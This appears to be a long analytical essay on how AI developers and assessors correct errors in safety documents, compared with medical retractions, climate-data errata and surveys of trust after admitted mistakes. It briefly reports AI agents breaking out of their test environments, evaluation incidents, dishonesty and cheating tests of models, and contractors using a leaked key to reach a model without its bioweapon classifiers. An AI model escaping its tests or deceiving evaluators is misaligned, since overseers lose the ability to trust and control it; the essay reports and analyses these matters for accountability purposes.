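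The most conspicuous mistake was in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on 9 June. The executive summary gave the alignment risk as "low", while the detailed section rated it "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary 16 days later, but until then anyone who read only the summary saw the wrong rating. In August, the company raised its rating for this kind of risk to "low" for other reasons.

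The same changelog lists both errors and new developments. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic changed its safeguards against using the model to develop competing AI systems. It then rewrote the card to describe the new safeguards and removed a footnote about the old ones. The first description was apparently correct at the time, so this was an update rather than an erratum. Anthropic kept the section on welfare concerns about the original safeguards and labelled it as referring to them, which is better than deleting it.

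Some corrections are trivial. Six days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic replaced "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget" in the description of one test. The same card also contains a change that could affect a risk conclusion. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts such a weapons project would need.

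Anthropic called this a clarification of its original meaning and argued that its earlier conclusions would hold under either wording. It printed the two versions side by side so readers can judge. In the June card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift" well-resourced threat actors, but that it did not cross the threshold. That conclusion would have been harder to defend under the old wording, which gives some reason to doubt Anthropic's account. A changelog that records only altered findings would miss a change like this in the standard behind an unchanged finding.

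### Charts that overstated dishonesty

The Mythos Preview card also contained a chart that seemed to contradict the text next to it. Anthropic had asked models about things that don't exist, such as made-up theories, first asking whether each thing was real and then asking about it as though it were. Anthropic counted a model as dishonest if it rejected the idea in the first case but accepted it in the second.

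The chart's caption reads "Dishonesty rate", and Mythos Preview has the highest bar, at 80%. But Anthropic wrote below the chart that Mythos Preview was the most consistent model and the most likely to push back on false premises. An outside reader pointed out the conflict and suggested that the chart showed the honesty rate instead. The reader saw the same problem in a chart of hallucination rates, where Mythos Preview appears to do worst although, according to the text, it did best.

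The reader's explanation is probably right, since one wrong label would explain each conflict. If so, the error made the model look much worse than it was, so there is little reason to suspect that Anthropic was trying to make its product look better. But the text could be wrong instead, and only the company's data can show which is. Anthropic's changelog of 8 April mentions neither chart. The company does not seem to have answered the reader publicly, although it may have fixed the charts in a later version.

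Anthropic could have caught this before publication. When the reader asked Opus 4.6 to look for problems in the card's charts, it listed the dishonesty chart first. Such a check takes almost no effort, though a person still has to discard the false alarms.

OpenAI made a similar mistake when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. A chart in its presentation showed a 50% rate of deception on coding tasks for the model, while the written announcement gave 16.5%. Sam Altman, its chief executive, acknowledged the same day that the launch charts contained errors. OpenAI could respond that quickly because viewers noticed at once and the correct figure was already online.

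### Eleven months without biological filters

The most serious correction concerns Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*. In its next risk report, published on 14 August 2026, the company disclosed that some of its bioweapon classifiers, programs that check conversations and block dangerous help, had been off for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives a detailed account.

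Anthropic pays contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers, which it uses in training. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms used for this work because of a setting intended only for internal use. The setting turned off both blocking and logging, so people reviewing flagged conversations would not have seen any from these platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, but often with checks that couldn't have stopped the kind of person the classifiers were meant to stop.

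To check whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors and staff had typed. The search marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

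This is fairly good evidence that the gap did little harm, because the search covered every message, not just a sample. But the evidence depends on how well one Claude model recognises dangerous biology, and it might have missed an expert who spread a request over many innocent-looking questions. Anthropic concluded that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

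Anthropic therefore changed the rating it had published in February, and now judges that the risk from its models at that time was "low", not "very low". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) identifies the affected category as non-novel chemical and biological weapons, meaning kinds that already exist. Anthropic explained that in February it had not considered its human feedback platforms as a possible source of risk.

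The February rating was an error of fact, since the gap was already nine months old when Anthropic published the rating. The authors didn't know about the gap, but the facts were in Anthropic's own systems. Unlike the IPCC in its glacier statement, Anthropic gave the old conclusion, the new one and the reason for the change.

Anthropic was slower to tell the public. If it both found and closed the gap in April, disclosure took about four months. The search may have taken much of that time, and Anthropic had good reason not to publicize the weakness while it was open. After April, though, it could have published a short notice that the February rating was under review. In its June card for Fable 5, Anthropic instead described its chemical and biological classifiers as deployed "with all recent frontier models", in a sentence that does not mention the contractor platforms.

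Anthropic handled another problem on the same platforms much faster, at least internally. In April an outsider told the company that a few contractors had obtained a key giving them access to models outside their assigned work. These models included Mythos Preview, which the contractors could use for about two weeks without the blocking classifiers. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it, according to The Next Web. The public account came months later, in the August report.

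Anthropic's April rating may also need correcting. In the Mythos Preview card of 7 April, the company again rated the risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The gap was open for almost the whole period before that card came out. If the gap justified changing the February rating, it probably justifies at least a note on the April one.

The August report also made a separate rating change that was easy to confuse with this one. Anthropic raised its current estimate of the risk from misaligned models, those that might act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". It cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests and added that its arguments probably still supported "very low". The update reflected greater uncertainty and did not imply that the February estimate had been wrong. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan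 to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with the models and the misalignment rating. According to The Next Web, most press coverage did the same.

The layout probably contributed to this, since the correction to the February rating is in section 4.6.1 of a 186-page report. Even *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's long commentary on the document, mentions the correction while discussing misalignment, although section 4 is about chemical and biological weapons. A notice attached to the February report would have reached the people most likely to rely on the old rating, and would have been harder to mistake for news about something else.

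METR, an outside reviewer, had already challenged a different part of the February report. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published on 8 May (METR, 2026), concludes that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. An erratum could not have resolved this because METR objected to the argument itself. METR published an original and an updated review together, each with an appendix on the differences between them, and promised another version if Anthropic's revisions changed its opinion.

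For the August report, Anthropic also asked its own model, Mythos 5, to compare the draft with internal documents and messages. The review criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected to the complete redaction of an incident that Anthropic could have described in general terms. Anthropic published these criticisms with the report and called them fair, but did not expand the sections concerned, for lack of time. The review was not independent, because Mythos 5 was assessing its maker's claims about similar models. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, could have requested an outside review but did not.

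### Edited, withdrawn and replaced claims

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out much of a hacking campaign. The company wrote in its announcement that the AI had made "thousands of requests per second". The next day it changed this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", and added a dated note with both versions. The first figure was at least hundreds of times too high. The main finding did not depend on it, but the speed of the attack helped make the story alarming, and many people had probably read the announcement before it was corrected.

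MIT Sloan, a business school, handled a bigger mistake less openly. In 2025 researchers there and at a security company published a working paper claiming that about 80% of the ransomware attacks they had studied involved AI. Security specialists, including Kevin Beaumont, objected that the paper offered no good evidence for this and attributed AI use to groups with no known connection to it. The school replaced the paper with a note saying it was being revised. Withdrawal was probably right, since the central claim was the problem, but the note didn't identify the disputed claim, so it gave little help to anyone who had already cited it.

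Forecasters face a different problem, because a model can be faulty before anyone knows whether its prediction is right. "AI 2027", a detailed scenario published in April 2025, relied partly on a model of how fast time horizons would grow. In one version, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

$$T(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \cdots) = 10T$$

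In June 2025 a critic writing as titotal argued, among other objections, that the starting horizon barely affected this version of the forecast, although it should matter a great deal. With a first doubling of four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at one hour or one second.

The authors accepted some of the criticism and defended other parts of their work. In December 2025 they released a new model, which predicted that coding would be fully automated a few years later than the old model had. They attributed most of the change to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. Because the revision combined corrections with changes of opinion, the later date does not show how wrong the original model was. It also does not show that the new forecast is more accurate, which can be judged only once the outcome is known.

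An evaluator can sometimes avoid the need for an erratum by reporting a flaw along with the result. The AI Security Institute did this in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, its account of how two OpenAI models beat its hardest simulated company network. It disclosed that a setup error had given the models more initial access than intended, which makes the result weaker evidence of what they could do from outside the network. Readers could account for this from publication, but only a new run without the extra access would show how much that access had helped.

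### The main cases compared

| Document | Error | Who found it | Published and corrected | Form of notice | Change to a risk conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 system card | Wrong figures on a cheating test | Not stated | May 2025; 5 August in another document, 2 September in the original | Addendum, then changelog | None listed |
| MIT Sloan paper | Unsupported claim about AI and ransomware | Outside specialists | 2025; withdrawn the same year | Replacement note | Main claim withdrawn |
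| Anthropic espionage report | Request rate far too high | Not stated | 13 November 2025; next day | Dated edit note | None |
| "AI 2027" timelines model | Growth curve barely affected by its starting point | Outside critic, among others | April 2025; new model in December | Replies, then a new model | Forecast moved later |
| METR time horizons | Penalty flattened the curves | Not stated | Corrected 3 March 2026 | Changelog line, then a post | None; recent figures fell by up to 20% |
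| Mythos Preview system card | Quotation from the wrong model | Not stated | 7 April 2026; next day | Changelog | None listed |
| Mythos Preview risk update | Overbroad account of red-teaming | Not stated | 7 April 2026; three days later | Changelog | None listed |
| Fable 5 system card | "Low" in place of "very low" in the summary | Not stated | 9 June 2026; 16 days later | Changelog | Summary only |
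| February 2026 Risk Report | Missed eleven-month safeguard gap | Anthropic | February 2026; 14 August | Section in the next report | Yes, from "very low" to "low" |

The fastest corrections were to wording, which someone could check against a source and fix in minutes. The only correction that raised a published risk rating took about six months and came out only with the next scheduled report. This doesn't prove that Anthropic delayed bad news, because investigating 133 million exchanges takes longer than deleting a quotation. But an average correction time would be a poor measure of how a company handles the errors that matter most.

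Not all the corrections favour their publishers. Anthropic lowered its models' reported test scores, admitted that it had done less red-teaming than it had said, and raised its February estimate of risk. It also withdrew an exaggerated claim about a cyberattack and a summary that overstated alignment risk.

### Missing from the record

Undiscovered errors cannot be counted. The biological classifiers were off for eleven months at a company that publishes hundreds of pages on its safeguards, and the same fault had switched off the records that might have revealed it. After OpenAI's agents broke out of their tests in the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and disclosed three incidents. Thezvi notes that the company had not noticed any of them before the review. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked in a follow-up letter which models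 and period the runs covered and whether Anthropic could affirm that there were no other incidents.

A list of corrections can also miss important omissions, because a report can leave something out without saying anything false. According to the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic put an early version of that model into internal use on 24 February 2026, the same month as its first Risk Report. The most capable model in that report was Opus 4.6, which is considerably weaker than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's policy requires a risk report to cover internal models only if they pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, so whether the report should have mentioned Mythos Preview depends on what the company already knew about it.

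A changelog lists only the changes its publisher chooses to include, and a report's web address usually leads to the newest version. Outsiders can detect an unlisted change only if someone saved the old version and compares it with the new one. Publishers could make this easy by keeping every version online, as Cochrane does with its medical reviews. Until they do, a long changelog is evidence that a company discloses some of its changes, but not that it discloses all of them.

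The record is also heavily weighted towards Anthropic, which reflects publishing habits more than accuracy. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. A company cannot correct safety claims it has not yet made, so ranking developers by how few errata they issue would reward those that disclose least. Dividing the corrections by the number of checkable claims each company publishes would be fairer, but it would still favour a company whose claims nobody outside has the data to check.

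## Whether corrections reach the people who used the wrong figure

An erratum helps only if the people who used the wrong figure find out about it. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with AI assessments. The best evidence comes from medicine, where journals retract unsound papers and researchers can track how later papers cite them. A retraction is more drastic and visible than an erratum, so a one-line correction probably reaches fewer people than studies of retractions suggest.

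### Citations to retracted papers

The broadest count comes from Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*. They searched about two million open-access articles for sentences citing any of the 7,813 papers listed as retracted in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. They found 13,252 such sentences in articles published after the year of the retraction. Only 722, or 5.4%, mentioned the retraction.

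That figure understates how effective the notices were, because an author who learns of a retraction usually won't cite the paper and so isn't counted. According to *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science*, a 1990 study of 82 medical papers found that they received about 35% fewer citations after retraction than they otherwise would have. So perhaps a third of potential users learned of the retraction and dropped the paper. Most of the others either missed the notice or saw it and cited the paper without mentioning it.

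Hsiao and Schneider also collected results from earlier studies, which vary widely.

| Retracted work | Later citations examined | Share mentioning the retraction |
|---|---|---|
| 54 papers on a radiology method | 559 | 1.1% |
| 265 papers in a medical database | 4,917 | 4.1% |
| 81 dentistry papers | 685 | 5.4% |
| 46 psychology papers | 131 | 16% |
| Two Covid-19 papers | 200 | 47.5% |
| Wakefield's paper on vaccines and autism, 2005–2010 | 322 | 38.2% |
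| The same paper, 2011–2018 | 502 | 71.7% |

*The Lancet* partly retracted Andrew Wakefield's paper in 2004 and fully retracted it in 2010, by which time it was notorious. Publicity clearly helps, but it doesn't explain the whole difference. Many authors cite a notorious paper as a scandal, so they would mention the retraction. Their citations don't show that people who had relied on the paper changed their minds.

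### Reviews and guidelines built on retracted trials

Systematic reviews are a closer comparison for AI assessments, because both combine other people's results. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, traced 1,330 retracted clinical trials and found 847 reviews that had included data from them. Of these reviews, 38% came out after at least one of their trials had been retracted, so their authors could have known. The rest came out earlier, and their authors could have learned of the retractions only by checking again after publication.

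Xu and colleagues then recalculated 3,902 of the reviews' pooled results without the retracted trials. The effect changed direction in 8.4% of them, gained or lost statistical significance in 16%, and changed in size by more than half in 15.7%. Most conclusions held, but finding out which ones required redoing the calculations. Results about harms changed direction more often than results about benefits (11.6% against 8%), and results that combined few studies were the most likely to change. AI risk assessments often have to rely on one or two measurements of a possible harm, so they are probably more vulnerable to a bad source than a typical medical review is.

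In one example, journals had retracted all eight trials that a review used to compare dizziness in patients given an anti-nausea drug or a placebo, which left no evidence for that comparison. A 2014 guideline that cited the review describes the safety of anti-nausea drugs as "well established".

157 guideline documents drew on the 68 reviews with the most seriously affected results. These guidelines did not necessarily give bad advice, because Xu and colleagues counted guidelines that used a review, and in another of their examples the guideline had not used the affected result. Their estimate that each retracted trial contaminates about three reviews leaves out the roughly three-quarters of trials that had not entered any of the reviews.

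*Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of affected reviews published a correction after a retraction. Emailing authors doesn't solve the problem. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* describes a randomised trial in which Avenell and colleagues sent one to three emails about 88 papers that had cited retracted work. After 12 months, only nine had published a notice. The trial compared emailing authors alone with also emailing co-authors or editors, so one person missing the emails can't explain the low number.

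### Why people miss a notice on the publisher's website

A publisher controls only its own copy of a paper. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* examined 120 retracted papers and found a median of three online versions of each, with as many as 18 for one paper. Universities and public archives hosted many of these copies, which often lacked the retraction label shown on the publisher's version. Only 98 of the 120 papers had a clear retraction label on any copy.

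Labelling the official copy isn't enough, because many authors don't go back to it. *Post retraction citations in context* (Bar-Ilan and Halevi, 2017) examined 238 documents that cited retracted Elsevier articles. The great majority cited them approvingly, although Elsevier's website carried a clear retraction notice. Some authors were probably using a copy they had downloaded earlier, and others may never have opened the article. One computer science paper, retracted partly because its content was nonsense, still received seven citations from other researchers.

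People may also repeat a claim without citing its source. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case study of 161 papers that cited work based on a retracted paper. Of these, 23 relied on the retracted information without citing the retracted paper, so a search for papers that cited it would have missed them. By contrast, *Propagation of errors in citation networks* followed a retracted paper from *Nature* and found no spread beyond the papers that cited it directly. The researchers thought this was partly because the paper was so prominent that anyone writing on the subject cited it. AI figures are more likely to be repeated without a source, since they circulate in news stories, speeches and translated summaries that rarely include references.

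Software can catch some of these problems. Er-Reguyeg found in *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* that the reference managers Zotero or EndNote would have flagged every retracted article in the study, including those that the website hosting them had not labelled properly. But these programs check a database of retractions, so they would not detect a line added to an evaluator's results page or a changelog in a system card.

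### The errata service for CMIP6 climate data

Climate modellers have designed a more complete system. CMIP6 is the sixth round of an international project in which modelling centres run the same experiments and share the results. In the previous round, the project listed errors on a wiki page, and users had to read all of it to find out whether their data had a problem. Levavasseur, Denvil and Ben Nasser, in *Errata system for CMIP6*, describe a replacement that attaches each error to the affected data. It works in 11 steps:

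1. Anyone who finds a problem emails the modelling centre that produced the data, or writes to a shared mailing list.
2. The centre checks whether the problem is real and whether somebody has already reported it.
3. An authorised person at the centre logs in. The system allows that person to post errors only for their own institute.
4. That person registers the error with a description, a severity level and a list of the affected dataset versions. The server gives the error a permanent number.
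5. The server adds this number to the record of each affected version. Every version has a persistent identifier, a code that leads to its record even if the data has moved or the centre has withdrawn it.
6. The centre sends corrected data to the data manager who will publish it, or asks for the old data to be withdrawn.
7. The data manager checks the version history, so that identical files don't appear under two version numbers.
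8. The data manager confirms that the centre has registered a reason for the change, and asks for one if it hasn't.
9. The publishing software gives the new version its own identifier and links it to the old one.
10. The data manager notifies the people involved and interested users by hand.
11. The centre closes the case as "resolved" or "wontfix".

The fourth step comes before the sixth, so users can learn that data is faulty before anyone has fixed it. The eighth step is meant to prevent unannounced edits. Users can also submit a list of the files they have and find out which ones have known errors, without reading about errors in other files.

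The severity levels would be useful in AI changelogs, which often list trivial and serious changes together. "Low" covers file management, "medium" covers descriptive labels that don't affect the values, and "high" covers errors in single values. "Critical" means the values could undermine an analysis and people should avoid using the data. The rules also require a description that makes sense to users, and give "wrong data" as an example of one that doesn't.

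One weakness of the system is that each centre judges complaints about its own data, and an outsider whose report it rejects cannot post a warning. When Levavasseur and colleagues wrote, the service was still in early testing and lacked automatic alerts and warnings before download, the two features that would matter most to busy users. Without them, users learned of an error only if they thought to check. The paper is a design document from that stage, so it can't show how many people the service eventually reached.

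An AI assessment body could copy much of this for its tables of test results by giving each number an identifier and a version. This would be harder for prose because a sentence, unlike a downloaded climate dataset, loses its identifier when somebody retypes it.

### Tracing the half-hour coding figure

The February 2026 Safety Report shows how a figure can spread beyond its original source. In their list of key developments, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could "reliably complete" some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. This claim is based on METR's 80% time horizon, the task length at which a model should succeed four times out of five. In a later chapter, they acknowledge that 80% is probably too low for unsupervised use in many professions, so "reliably" seems too strong.

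The Safety Report cites METR's original March 2025 paper for the half-hour figure. But the number probably describes GPT-5, which METR added to its results page that August with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. That horizon matches the "just over two hours" given elsewhere in the report. METR announced its March 2026 correction on the results page, so someone watching only the cited paper might have missed it.

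The correction almost certainly doesn't make the half-hour figure too high. METR calculates the 80% horizon as

$$h_{80} = h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve. The mistaken penalty made *β* too small, which generally lowered 80% horizons. Suppose a model had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and a *β* of 0.815, which gives an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. If the correction cut the 50% horizon by 5% and raised *β* to 0.9, the 80% horizon would rise to about 28 minutes. These changes are only an illustration, but a small increase would leave "about half an hour" intact.

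The comparison with the previous year is less certain. METR notes that the mistake had a larger effect on the 80% horizons of earlier models. The figure for a year earlier may therefore have been closer to 10 minutes than the Safety Report implied, or even above 10 minutes, and progress may have been somewhat slower. Other modelling choices matter more than the penalty, since some reasonable curves would double recent models' 80% horizons. METR has also adopted a larger set of tasks since it made the measurements used in the Safety Report. It keeps the two sets of results under separate version numbers, so readers are less likely to mistake a change of method for a correction.

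Bengio and colleagues do not seem to have amended the report. On 24 February, a week before METR's correction, they deposited a copy in a public archive that numbers each version, so readers could see any revision there. Revising that copy would not change the one on the report's website or the copies other people had already made. For example, the law blog post *AI Safety* (2026) reproduced the half-hour sentence word for word on the day the report came out.

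The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report gave a different number in its press release. It said that AI could complete some software tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours", without giving a success rate. Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape* repeated this wording. The claim is defensible, because METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, though it failed every time on another third. But someone who had read only the press coverage would not recognise an erratum about "half an hour" as a correction to what they had read.

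The Australian government wrote only that capabilities had "continued to improve", so its summary needs no correction, but it is much less informative.

### Errors the authors could not have known about

The IPCC's test covers only errors that a report's authors could have avoided. It would probably not require an erratum for the half-hour sentence, even if the number had changed, because finding METR's mistake meant rerunning METR's analysis. The IPCC's own upstream errors, about the glaciers and the Netherlands, aren't a precedent because someone involved in writing the report could have prevented each one.

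The test is a reasonable way to judge whether authors were careless, but a wrong number misleads readers who rely on it even if the authors weren't at fault. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, focuses on whether a review depended on the bad source. According to its guidelines, quoted in *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science*, reviews that relied on articles retracted later "may themselves need to be corrected or retracted". This is a better rule for AI assessments because one evaluator's mistake can affect many documents.

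Leaving room for judgement is sensible because many upstream errors do not change the conclusion. Publishing a full erratum for each one would make the important errata harder to find. For minor cases, an assessment body could attach a short note to report that the source has been corrected and whether the conclusion changes. This would also avoid blaming authors for someone else's mistake.

Somebody would have to check the sources for corrections, and the email trial suggests that authors won't volunteer to do this after publication. Checking every reference would be impractical, but an assessment body could list the sources behind the numbers in its summary and assign a staff member to recheck them each month. Evaluators could help by writing to that person whenever they change a result. For the half-hour figure, the staff member would have needed to ask METR for the corrected 80% horizons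 of two models, the one behind "half an hour" and the one behind "under 10 minutes".

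## Surveys and experiments on trust after an admitted error

Readers who learn of a correction may think better of the people who issued it for being honest, or worse of them for having been wrong. Officials who expect the second reaction have a reason to say as little as possible. Polls from around the winter of 2009–10 are an obvious place to look for that reaction, since the IPCC acknowledged its glacier error in January 2010 and the InterAcademy Council thought poor communication had helped lower trust in climate science.

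### American polls

Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2012), in *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, compared two nationally representative surveys of American adults, one of 2,164 people in October and November 2008 and one of 1,001 people between 24 December 2009 and early January 2010. The share who trusted scientists as a source of information about global warming fell by nine points, to 74%, and the share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%.

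The researchers attribute part of the fall to the emails hacked from the University of East Anglia. In the second survey, 29% of respondents had heard of the emails, and about a quarter had followed the story at least a little. Of those who had followed it, 53% said it had lowered their trust in climate scientists, 43% said it had made no difference, and 5% said it had raised their trust.

That 53% is about 13% of all American adults, enough in principle to account for the whole nine-point fall. But people are poor judges of what changed their minds, and many of those who reported losing trust may have had little to begin with. Among people who had followed the story, 80% of conservatives said they trusted scientists less, compared with 9% of liberals. An individualistic outlook predicted the loss of trust better than conservative politics did. These breakdowns rest on only 236 people, but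 the gap between conservatives and liberals is far too large to be due to chance.

The survey provides almost no evidence about the effect of the glacier error on trust. Fieldwork ended at least ten days before the *Sunday Times* made the 2035 date a major story, and the questions covered only the emails. The IPCC's statement came out on 20 January, so it can't have caused the fall in trust by early January.

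A later survey by the same team is more useful here. In May 2011, 76% of Americans trusted scientists on global warming, two points more than just before the glacier story broke. The share who thought warming was happening had risen from 57% to 64%. So the error had no visible lasting effect on American opinion, although trust might have recovered further without it. Americans also heard little about the error. Common Dreams reported in February 2010 that the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* had each run one print article in the days after the story broke, while British, Indian and Australian outlets covered it heavily.

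Leiserowitz and colleagues list several other possible causes of the decline before 2010. Unemployment had risen from 6.6% to 10%, and people who are worried about their jobs tend to worry less about other things. Television news coverage of climate change had dropped to about a fifth of its 2007 peak. December 2009 was unusually cold and snowy. A new president who had promised to act on climate change may also have reassured some voters. None of these explains the whole decline. Gallup had already recorded a drop in the spring of 2009, before the emails or the snow. A recession also explains lower concern about the climate better than it explains lower trust in scientists.

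### British polls

*Climate Science, the Public and the News Media* (Shuckburgh, Robison and Pidgeon, 2012) reports that the share of British people who thought the climate was changing fell from 83% in November 2009 to 75% in February 2010. The polling company Populus asked the same question both times, but the emails, the failed Copenhagen summit and the glacier story all came in the three months between the polls.

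Populus also asked in February whether people had heard about flaws in climate science, and 57% had. PoliticalBetting's *Is the climate issue going to give Dave a headache?* (2010) reports that 11% of this group had become less convinced of the risks of climate change and 16% more convinced. Most said the stories about emails and glaciers had made no difference.

Of the whole public, that is about 6% who became less convinced and 9% who became more convinced. Yet the share who did not believe in global warming rose by ten points over the same period, from 15% to 25%. Either people misreported how the stories had affected them, or something else caused most of the rise. The weather is one possible cause, since Pearce (2013) points out that the polls took place during Britain's coldest winter in 31 years. The question also covered the emails and the glaciers together, so their effects cannot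 be separated.

Polls about trust are even harder to compare. On 3 and 4 December 2009, after the emails but before most people had heard about the glacier error, YouGov found that 41% of the British public trusted climate scientists to tell the truth about global warming and 44% did not. When Shuckburgh and colleagues surveyed 1,007 people in March 2011, 38% agreed that climate scientists could be trusted, 34% disagreed and 25% chose neither. The second survey offered a middle option, which probably drew answers from both sides, so the similar levels of trust don't necessarily mean that the glacier error did little harm.

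Question wording strongly affects the results. LSE's *Submission to inquiry on ‘Climate’* (2014) reports that 69% of respondents to a February 2013 YouGov survey trusted "senior academics working in the field of climate science" a great deal or a fair amount. Trust is unlikely to have nearly doubled in two years. A change in wording can evidently shift the result more than a single error in a long report plausibly could, so only repeated, identical questions are much use for detecting the effect of an error.

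### How long attention lasted

Two environmental scientists, William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith, avoided the problem of wording by counting internet searches. Kelly (2014), in *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science*, describes how they used Google Trends to follow searches about climate change in English, Chinese and Spanish from 2004 to 2013. Searches for "climategate" halved about every six days. If interest decays at that rate, the share of the peak that remains after *t* days is

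$$S(t) = 2^{-t/6}$$

This gives about 8% after 22 days, close to the observed 10%, and less than 1% after 40 days. If interest in the glacier story faded at a similar rate, almost nobody in the general public would still be looking for an erratum issued under the IPCC's eight-month procedure.

Searches for "global warming hoax", which the researchers used as a sign of scepticism, were more common in the year before the two controversies than in the year after. University of Oxford's *Climate disputes have little effect on the public, says study* reports that these searches did not clearly rise even when searches for "Himalayan glaciers" peaked. Hope (2014), in *What Google searches can (and can’t) reveal about climate skepticism*, describes a small, brief spike, weaker than the one after the emails.

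Anderegg concluded that the idea of permanent damage to public trust was "just not true". The search data can't support such a strong claim. Some people stop searching because they have lost interest, and others because they have made up their minds. Someone who types "global warming hoax" may be looking for a rebuttal. Goldsmith himself warned Hope against reading motives into searches, and the published study states that the data give no insight into changes of opinion.

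The average also obscures a small group that stayed interested. *Conspiratory fascination versus public interest* (Lewandowsky, 2014), a reply to the study, compared Google searches for "climategate" with the word's frequency on climate-sceptic blogs. The bloggers' interest kept growing after the public's had faded, according to DeSmog's *Climate Deniers Still Tout Debunked Conspiracy 5 Years On While Public* (2014). An assessment body may therefore face a few weeks of general attention, then years of attention from people who want to discredit it.

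### Scientists who admit a flaw

Unlike pollsters, experimenters can give randomly chosen groups the same story with one detail changed. In a 2016 study by Friederike Hendriks and colleagues, people read a flawed science blog post. According to *Rainer Bromme on trust in science*, a set of notes on a talk about this research, either the author or another expert pointed out the flaw.

In *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021), readers thought that a blogger who admitted drawing too general a conclusion from someone else's results was less expert, but more honest and better-intentioned. Assessment bodies also interpret other people's results, so this error is closer to their situation than a flawed experiment would be. The lower rating for expertise is a concern for them because governments consult them mainly for their expertise.

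Altenmüller and colleagues ran two experiments with 702 participants in total. In the first, 337 German speakers read an invented interview with a psychologist called Dr. Romberg, who looked back on an old study. Depending on the version, he said either that he now doubted the findings because the study had weaknesses or that they were probably right because it had none. He then said he would apply none, some or many of the reforms psychologists were debating, such as sharing data openly, again depending on the version.

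Admitting weaknesses raised ratings of the researcher's integrity and benevolence by about 0.3 points on a six-point scale. It had no clear effect on ratings of his expertise or on whether people would believe his future research. Promising reforms raised integrity and benevolence ratings by about 1.2 points, and also raised ratings of his expertise and credibility. Readers did not care whether he promised some reforms or many. When he admitted weaknesses but refused to change anything, they rated his integrity at 3.8, compared with 4.7 when he denied any weakness but accepted some reforms.

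The IPCC's officers took the less successful of these approaches in their statement on the glacier error, expressing regret without promising reform. An assessment body that wants credit for admitting a mistake should probably also say what it will do differently.

The apparent benefit of admitting weaknesses may instead be a penalty for denying them. Few scientists would volunteer that an old study "has no weaknesses", and a reader might find this arrogant whether or not the study was sound. The second experiment supports this reading, because the researchers found that the difference came largely from the version in which the scientist did not criticize himself.

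The participants were also unusually attentive. They came from university mailing lists, social networks and science blogs, and the researchers excluded 184 of the 521 people who finished the first experiment. Of those excluded, 105 had failed questions about whether Dr. Romberg had criticised his study or accepted reforms. Such exclusions are reasonable for testing a theory, but an assessment body's audience will include people who skim its erratum and remember only that something was wrong.

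### Reputation after a failed replication

Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, used a comparison that is less favourable to admission. They told 4,786 American adults only that "Researcher X" had found an interesting result and published it, and asked them to rate the researcher's ability and ethics. The same people then rated the researcher again after each of eight possible sequels. The researchers reported each change as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two average ratings divided by their standard deviation:

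$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{after}} - \bar{x}_{\text{before}}}{s}$$

The standard deviation was about two points on a 13-point scale, so a *d* of 0.5 means a change of about one point.

| What happened next | Change in perceived ability | Change in perceived ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Another researcher repeated the study successfully | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| Researcher X repeated it, failed and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
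| Researcher X repeated it, failed and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| Researcher X moved on without checking the result | −0.50 | −0.40 |

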